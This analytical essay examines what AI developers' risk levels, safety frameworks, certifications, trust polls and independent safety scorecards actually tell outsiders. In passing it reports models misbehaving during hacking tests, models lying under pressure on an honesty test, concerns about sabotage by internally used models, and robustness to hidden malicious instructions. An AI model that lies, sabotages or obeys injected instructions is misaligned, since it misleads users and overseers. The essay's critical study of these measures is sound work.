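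A developer's argument about its model's risk ends in a label such as "low" or "very low", which is hard to interpret. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The company raised the estimate because it had become less sure of itself, which is a sensible reason, but an outsider who saw only the label couldn't have known that.

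Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. It had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers had not run on any of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people used the platforms, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations and had been vetted only by outside vendors. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off their logs. For those eleven months, the ASL-3 label described protection that Anthropic believed it had but that was missing from these platforms. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

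Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading how much Anthropic chose to disclose. A company that wanted only to look safe would be unlikely to volunteer so much. He still assumes that Anthropic hasn't silently left out the worst, and other readers have little choice but to do the same. In an unusual internal check, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to company messages and code and asked it to review the misalignment chapter. The resulting review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms, but its own model is not an independent reviewer.

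GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a brief outside assessment, written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

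### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create new routes to such harm. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

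OpenAI first used the High label in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. A model met the biological threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Staff tested the agent with questions about planning such a threat and fixing laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. It therefore added a fast filter to spot biological topics and a second AI model to judge the flagged conversations. OpenAI took a similar precaution for hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

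At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommended in July that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to override the group. OpenAI publishes the model's level and a summary of the tests in a system card.

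Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. It sets a lower alert threshold for each level, so that there is a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the alert threshold for hacking. DeepMind then looked more closely and judged that the model had not reached the critical level. It published both findings in a separate report on the model, but someone who read only that the model had reached no critical level would not know that it had reached an alert threshold.

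The framework assigns decisions at DeepMind to internal governance councils. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes.

Meta's framework of February 2025 sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk, according to whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario that Meta had described in advance. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that adds little to what other tools already allow can stay in a lower tier, however dangerous those tools are. Meta has since published a fuller framework that covers loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute still wanted the company to make its thresholds measurable and set up audits.

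xAI's framework of August 2025 has unusually definite numbers. One criterion for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. Anyone with access to the model could check this, which is more than most thresholds offer, but a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass. In any case the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, and considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding. (It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.)

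### What an outsider can learn from a level

A high safety level indicates both that a model could do more harm and that it has stronger safeguards. Suppose Corvale's old model has no special safeguards and could cause one unit of expected harm a year. The new model could cause 100 units without safeguards, so Corvale assigns it to Level 3 and adds safeguards that stop 99% of the harm. That leaves one unit, the same as before. Safeguards that stopped 95% would leave five units, and safeguards that stopped 99.9% would leave a tenth of a unit. The model is at Level 3 in all three cases, so the public would need to know the percentage to tell whether it was safer than the old one.

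Developers can therefore use the same kind of label for opposite purposes. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the label was partly a warning, as Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated sheet for corporate customers, uses the lower level to reassure them, stating that a model that could operate a computer remained at ASL-2 and so needed no stronger protection. A low level is reassuring provided the tests would have caught a dangerous model. A high level can also serve as advertising, since only a very capable model needs one.

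A level also covers only certain attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the company first applied ASL-3, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely through a jailbreak, which may well be right. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that nation-state attackers with novel techniques are also out of scope, and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can stop them. A customer would be unlikely to infer these exclusions from the label "ASL-3 security".

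Comparing labels between companies is even harder. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic's scaling policy has none, even though hacking incidents prompted much of its August risk report. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months later. If OpenAI calls one model High and Google DeepMind reports that another has reached no critical level, the second isn't necessarily less dangerous.

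A label can also stay the same when what it describes changes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after launch, to reduce false alarms. Anthropic didn't change the model's name. It has also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Until May 2026 a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant groups; now it has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the threat it has in mind. In its August report, it accepts that current models may give significant help but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, who finds the new wording too narrow, says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects developers to change a threshold if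 a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Withholding a model is the strongest label a developer can give it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, but released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists had published a replica.

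The lack of visible harm doesn't prove that the warning was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that it was unsure. But outsiders couldn't test the full model for most of that year, so they had to take OpenAI's claims about its danger and quality largely on trust.

In April 2026, Anthropic similarly decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in its capabilities. The concern was hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected companies and security specialists used the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company's most prominent safety decision of the year was not based on its own safety levels.

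DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who again suspected advertising and saw the emphasis on safety as an attempt to persuade customers that Anthropic had the most powerful technology, though it considers the restriction itself reasonable. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's own search through Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws an older model or ordinary security tools would have found.

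Defenders mostly need to find flaws, places where a program mishandles some input, so that they can fix them, while attackers need to build an attack that works. A count of flaws found is therefore evidence about the benefit Glasswing was supposed to bring, and much less about the danger that justified holding the model back. Anthropic's later safeguards make a similar distinction. Fable 5.1, released to the public in September, lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks riskier kinds of hacking work.

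In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes some risky questions to a weaker model, in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went to a small group of approved users. Anthropic had said in April that wider access depended on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and Anthropic itself decided when they were. The announcement used the withheld model's name as a selling point, introducing Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use".

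Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic some sales, which makes it a more expensive signal than a policy document. But it was better evidence of the model's capability than of the company's caution, because a company with a mediocre model could not have kept up the claim for long once experienced security teams had used it. A careless company with an excellent model might also have wanted two months of publicity and a list of important partners. I find it hard to see how an outsider could tell from the decision alone whether the motive was caution or publicity.

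Developers can also use a model internally while withholding it from customers. The August risk report disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for tasks including writing software and generating training data. It had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, even though the policy's concern about sabotage applies most to models used inside AI companies.

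### Labels for buyers

Most corporate customers will never read a risk report. They are more likely to see a certificate on a supplier's website. The main one for AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate from Schellman, an accredited auditing firm. Several large cloud providers have it too.

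An outside auditor checks this label, but the certificate covers only a management process. The company must define which activities the certificate covers, assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, choose controls and review the results. The auditor examines whether the company has this process and follows it. The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice. Corvale could decide that a one-week test was enough for a homework assistant, document its reasons, run the test before each release and pass the audit. A buyer would still learn something from the certificate, because a company with no process would fail. But two certified companies could have products of very different quality.

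Developers' claims at a product launch are about the model itself, and usually nobody outside the company certifies them. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as its "most aligned frontier model yet", based largely on its own automated tests of behaviour. Such claims normally compare a model with the company's earlier ones, and the ranking can depend on the measure. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, and it was less honest under pressure than other recent models. It was also Anthropic's most robust model so far on one outside test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, so an announcement that cited only that test would be both accurate and flattering.

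A better-behaved model can also do more harm in total. If Corvale's old assistant misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and handles a million tasks a year, it causes 1,000 incidents a year. A new one that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 is Corvale's most aligned model yet, but if customers give it 50 million tasks a year, it will cause 5,000 incidents. Those incidents will probably be worse if customers also give it access to their bank accounts.

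Safety sheets for business customers mix different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's sheet lists ASL-2 alongside the company's research on deceptive models, an outside leaderboard on which Claude did well and praise from customers. In it, Anthropic promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". These benefits mostly protect the buyer. The safety level comes from a policy about catastrophes that would mainly hurt other people, so it is weak evidence that the buyer will have less downtime or fewer fines.

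Apple bases an app's age rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, so the age label parents see on a chatbot in the App Store starts out as another self-assessment. Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media for families, tests chatbots directly. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers as high risk. It had previously rated Claude, which is meant for adults, as minimal risk. It isn't entirely independent of the industry, because it has a partnership with OpenAI, whose products it rates. These ratings concern the product, including whether it gives a child unsafe advice about drugs or mental health. They aren't meant to cover biological weapons, so Claude could be rated minimal risk for families in the same year that Anthropic put its best model under ASL-3.

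## What trust surveys measure, and how companies use them

In spring 2026, Americans trusted Anthropic and OpenAI about equally by one measure, but Anthropic ranked 53 places higher by another. Both results came from established pollsters, who had asked different people different questions.

### All adults, or only people who know the company

Morning Consult, an American polling firm, asks people how much they trust each of several thousand brands to do the right thing. They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or say they don't know. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026 and the change in net trust over the year to April. In the table, the column for adults with an opinion shows net trust divided by the share of adults who expressed one.

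| Brand | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | No opinion (%) | Net trust, all adults | Net trust, adults with an opinion | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38 | 15 | 47 | +23 | +43 | +6.0 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | +9 | +16 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | +8 | +12 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | +8 | +31 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| xAI | about 9 | 11 | 80 | about −2 | about −10 | −5.5 |

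Among all adults, OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic have nearly the same net trust. But 73% of adults have no opinion of Anthropic. Excluding them, its net trust is about 31 points, well ahead of OpenAI's 16. Rounding in the percentages could move Anthropic's figure by several points, but not below OpenAI's. Measured distrust also depends on who is counted. Only 11% of adults distrust xAI, compared with 23% for OpenAI, but among people who have heard of xAI the share is 37%, the fifth highest of the 3,198 brands Morning Consult tracks.

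The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, only counts ratings from people who know the company. The Harris Poll first asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, made the list. In February and March, a second sample rated companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each company. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026).

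Those ranks measure more than trust. Raters score each company on seven dimensions, including trust and character but also business trajectory and, since 2026, relevance (how present and meaningful the company is in society). A company can therefore climb the list because it is growing. With 325 raters, even a simple percentage has a margin of error of more than five points, so a company's exact rank doesn't mean much, though a gap of 53 places is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranks alone don't show how much of that gap comes from the choice of raters and how much from the questions.

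The people who know Anthropic are unrepresentative of the country. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March about which companies they had heard of. About 96% knew Google, 74% OpenAI, 47% Anthropic and 15% xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a fictional company included in the list, so few people seem to have been choosing names at random. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 percentage points higher among voters with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school, 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and about 12 points higher among men than women.

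Such differences can raise a company's score even if nobody likes it better than its competitors. Suppose 40% of adults are graduates. Their net trust in any AI company they know is 20 points, and everyone else's is −10. A company that everyone knows will score 2. Corvale, known to 80% of graduates and 20% of the rest, will score about 12 among people who know it, because nearly three-quarters of them are graduates. In reality, graduates and men do trust AI brands more than other people do, which should help Anthropic among those who know it, but Democrats trust them less than Republicans do. Anthropic's audience may also be getting richer and more educated as it grows. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* found that awareness of Claude had risen 13 points in four months, almost entirely among people who earned over $100,000 or had postgraduate degrees.

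Trust scores also depend on whether the question names a company or its product. Morning Consult found net trust of 18 points for ChatGPT in the United States, twice the figure for OpenAI. Gemini leads OpenAI by 14 points but ChatGPT by only 5, so a table that lists Gemini and OpenAI compares one company's product with another company's name. The name used can also affect whether people recognise xAI. In Alvarez and colleagues' survey, 15% of voters had heard of "XAI", while 51% of adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)".

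Gemini was the only one of the ten leading AI brands to gain much trust over the year, and seven lost some. Most of the smaller changes could be noise. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000 respondents, the margin of error on a year's change is about 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, so neither company's trust clearly changed. Gemini's 6-point gain is too big to be chance if the samples had more than about 1,000 people.

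### Asking customers

Other pollsters ask users how satisfied they are with the products. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) scores companies from 0 to 100, and covered AI for the first time in 2026. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), a survey of 2,711 adults, reports scores of 76 for Gemini, 74 for Microsoft's Copilot, 73 for Claude and ChatGPT, and 71 for Grok and Perplexity. Grok scored only two points below Claude, although its maker is among the most distrusted brands in the country. But 56% of the adults surveyed had not used any AI platform recently, and people who dislike a company can avoid its chatbot, so their views may not affect its score.

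ACSI also asks users about trust. Its *AI Platforms* (2026) gives the six platforms together a score of 74 for trustworthiness, output accuracy, and the look and feel of the interface, and 72 for data security and privacy. Users can judge an interface by looking at it, but they have hardly any way to judge how well a company protects their data. The similar scores could be a coincidence, or they could arise because people who like a chatbot give it good marks for everything.

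YouGov, another polling firm, tracks AI tools daily, and its results depend heavily on who is answering. Its *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) covers adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days. ChatGPT was the favourite tool of 33.7% of them, Gemini of 18.2% and Claude of 6.1%. YouGov also scores perceived accuracy by subtracting the share who think a tool gives inaccurate information from the share who think it gives accurate information. ChatGPT scored 30.3, Gemini 25.3 and Claude 14.4.

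Only 59.3% of these AI users had heard of Claude. Among those who had, its accuracy score was 24.3, which is its overall score of 14.4 divided by 0.593. For ChatGPT, which 94.3% had heard of, the same calculation raises the score from 30.3 to about 32. This cuts ChatGPT's lead over Claude from 16 points to about 8, so about half of the lead came from being better known. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) showed the same effect in Britain, where Claude's score rose from 1.9 to 5.2 when YouGov counted only people who had heard of it.

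The order changes again when YouGov asks customers about their experience. In YouGov's July figures, ChatGPT led Claude by 22.4 to 15.2 on general likability among people aware of each, but Claude led by 62.5 to 55.0 on customer satisfaction. From February to July, Claude's satisfaction score among current and former American users was 59.3, the highest of any tool, and ChatGPT's was 53.5 (Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (2026)). TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Claude also came first in Britain.

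Most of Claude's users sought it out. In February, 6% of American adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). A small group of enthusiasts is often more satisfied than a large and varied public, whatever the product.

### What the answers depend on

Trust scores vary widely between countries, which is the clearest sign that they depend on more than a company's conduct. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust was 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. OpenAI's testing and security can't differ enough between Canada and Nigeria to explain a gap of 77 points. Some of the gap may come from how people in different countries use survey scales. Morning Consult's averages for Africa, South America and Asia are all 50 or higher, while the four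 English-speaking countries it groups as the Anglosphere average about 10.

A well-known parent company helps people form an opinion of an AI brand, though not always a good one. Gemini and Meta AI are each trusted by 38% of Americans, but twice as many people distrust Meta AI as distrust Gemini. Meta AI is also the only AI brand that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about. Laughlin attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. Google's name seems to help more. In Japan, where Gemini has caught up with ChatGPT in net trust, Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic. Laughlin calls this a structural advantage for Gemini. But Gemini may also have gained trust by getting better. Showing people the same chatbot under different names would test how much the name matters.

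People who use AI more usually trust the companies more. In ACSI's survey, paying subscribers gave Gemini 82 and ChatGPT 80, compared with 76 and 73 among users overall. Good experiences may create trust, or people who already trust a company may be more willing to pay it. The trend over time suggests that more use isn't enough on its own to raise trust. Average net trust in ten AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026, while the share of Americans using chatbots kept rising, to 49%. Generation Z, the youngest adults, use AI for a wide range of tasks but are the least trusting of the brands and the least satisfied of any generation.

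People with higher incomes trust AI companies much more. Across Morning Consult's AI brands, net trust is 23.7 points among people earning over $100,000 and 7.8 among those earning under $50,000. On a separate question in May about whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly, the companies scored +11 with the richer group and −22 with the poorer one. People with higher incomes use AI more and may expect to gain more from it, or to lose less. Neither group knows much about how developers test their models.

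Trust also varies with political affiliation. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Both groups were rating the same company, so its safety practice can't by itself explain the widening gap. Republicans and Democrats may care about different harms, or they may be reacting to the White House's embrace of the industry. Morning Consult found a similar split across AI brands. Republicans' net trust held near 18 points, while Democrats' fell from over 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April.

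Anthropic had a gap of only one point between the parties. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios it was the exception among AI firms that had "all shifted to the right". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This refusal may have improved its reputation, in which case people were responding to something it had done about safeguards. But raters may also have liked its product, or simply approved of a company that stood up to the government. *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (Harris Poll, 2026) groups Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as companies that offer people durable, reliable relationships, a category that does not assess model testing.

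Reputations can also recover quickly. According to the Harris Poll, the companies that gained the most in 2026 had previously been caught up in culture wars and consumer backlash, including Tesla and UnitedHealth Group. Those companies may have improved, or the public may have lost interest in the controversies.

### The few questions about safety

Almost none of these measures concern safety practice. Morning Consult, YouGov and ACSI sell data to companies that want to track their brands, and a score for accuracy is more useful to a marketing department than one for server security.

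Morning Consult's May survey gave 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products. Two other statements, that the companies sincerely want to limit harm and that they respond quickly when their products cause it, also got 13% each. Far more people, a third, agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Many people probably have no view, so the 13% who called the companies upfront don't imply that the other 87% think they hide risks. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to access, got only 31%.

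People trust AI companies as a group less than they trust the brands they know. In Morning Consult's data, ten named brands had average net trust of 8.5 points in April, but when the firm asked in May whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the net figure was −14. Other national polls also found low trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

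In June, Verasight asked directly about self-assessment: whether 1,690 adults trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. A majority (56%) weren't familiar enough with the situation to say, while 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic. When asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies.

Surveys without a "don't know" option can give very different results. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman with 31%. Google's Sundar Pichai got 26% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 24%, although Gemini leads Morning Consult's brands and Anthropic is far above OpenAI in the Axios Harris ranking.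 *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) presents the results as evidence of deep loathing. But the published "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to 100%, so someone who had never heard of Amodei may well have been counted as distrusting him.

### What a company gains by publishing a survey

In the largest of these surveys, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the AI company Anthropic in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June as the first Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%.

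The figure is probably sound. An outside firm did the fieldwork, the national margin of error is 0.6 points, and polls that Anthropic had no part in also found little trust. But wording affects the results even in a huge sample. Quinnipiac's figure may be nine points higher because people are more willing to say they trust companies' leaders to some extent than to let the companies make decisions about AI.

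Anthropic's decision to publish an unflattering survey result is weak evidence of how careful it is, because the question was about AI companies in general and Anthropic gave no score for itself. Suppose the result lowers trust in five developers by 10 points each, but readers' respect for the publisher's honesty raises trust in it by 20. The publisher gains 10 points overall, while the other four lose 10 each. A careless developer that cared only about its image could therefore choose to publish too. A result that showed Anthropic behind a competitor would hurt its reputation more, so publishing it would be better evidence of honesty.

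The survey also supports Anthropic's position on policy. It found that 71% of Americans want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and that 47% rank legal liability for AI companies among the top three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity. In the same announcement, Anthropic pointed to its own proposals for mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous systems. Anthropic may sincerely want those rules, which would also bind it, and still benefit from showing that they are popular. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

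Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly. If it asks the same trust question each time and publishes every result, it will be less able to pick the favorable ones. It has also said that the survey's scope will evolve, which is reasonable for a fast-moving subject but would allow Anthropic to drop a question that produces awkward results.

Some time before the 2026 results, Amazon, which develops AI models as well as running a retail business, published a post about its places in four rankings. It reported that it was the third most trusted brand in the United States and the first among technology brands on Morning Consult's list, and eighth in the Axios Harris poll. The post may well be accurate, but the rankings are poor evidence about Amazon's AI models, because people who say they trust Amazon are probably thinking of parcels and refunds.

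With enough rankings, most companies can find one they do well in. In 2026 Google could truthfully have advertised first place among AI brands for net trust, OpenAI first place for preference and accuracy, Anthropic first place for customer satisfaction, and Microsoft the chief executive whom young adults trust most on AI. Suppose an average company has a 10% chance of a top place in any one ranking. Across ten independent rankings, it has a 65% chance of a top place in at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and it can leave the rest out of its advertisements.

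Some pollsters limit how companies can use their results. ACSI, for instance, forbids companies to use its AI results in advertising without written consent. This rule stops a company from misquoting a score, but it doesn't require the company to disclose bad scores.

Advertising a trust ranking can improve a company's next ranking. If Corvale announces that it is the country's most trusted homework assistant, some parents will trust it for that reason and say so in the next poll, without having learned anything about how it tests its model or protects its servers.

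## Independent safety grades, and how they compare with public trust

Testing whether public trust in AI companies tracks their safety practice requires comparing the survey results with a separate measure of what the companies do. The best measures available are scorecards, in which an outside body grades several companies by the same criteria. Three scorecards cover most of the developers in Morning Consult's surveys.

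### What the scorecards grade

The broadest independent safety grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety, which means plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

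Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each taking the domains closest to their own field. They graded against written standards, not on a curve. In risk assessment, for example, a B means robust tests with limited outside review, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

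Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (OpenAI has a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text, so the numbers are a better guide than the letters.)

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks, not whether the companies follow them. A company could therefore in principle score 100% by promising all the right things and then ignoring them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to the frameworks of twelve companies. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other industries, to judge how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, Anthropic scored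 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated even the best of these "weak".

The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures disclosure. It gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they had made public. Some of these bear on safety, such as risk thresholds, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Others include the amount of water used to train a model and the names of the company's biggest corporate customers. The average score was 41. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46 and xAI 14.

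| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Transparency rank among these companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | 4 |
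| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 7 |

The scorecards agree fairly well. The rank correlation between the Safety Index and the Transparency Index is 0.79 across the eight companies that appear in both, even though the Transparency Index covers models that were a year older. Anthropic ranks ahead of the other frontier developers on all three scorecards. The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download. It ranks fourth of the eight on transparency but seventh on safety.

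This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three scorecards aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute built its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI's criteria and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. All three scorecards also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes well about safety tends to do well on each of them.

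### How well the grades measure safety practice

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this dependence. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. It doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, so Corvale's poorly secured server probably wouldn't have lowered its grade. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Institute's reviewers pointed to a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly recommends using the Index to compare how suppliers govern themselves, but not to rank their products.

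A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into being graded. Wan and colleagues showed each company its initial score and invited a reply. The corrections and new disclosures that followed raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Only one point separates DeepSeek (32) from Meta (31), so one more small correction or disclosure could have changed their order. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025.

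Between the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index, xAI's grade fell from C+ to D for information sharing and from C− to F for governance, but rose from F to D− for risk assessment. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which xAI had done for earlier editions but not for the July 2026 one. Its fall in the rankings therefore partly reflects how little outsiders could find out about it. It is fair to mark a company down for that, but it is not the same as evidence that the company had become more dangerous.

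Reviewers also had to decide how to grade companies they knew almost nothing about. Some found too little information to evaluate governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

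The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the seven experts agreed. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, report that two people scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each said yes to a random third of the items would agree more than half the time.

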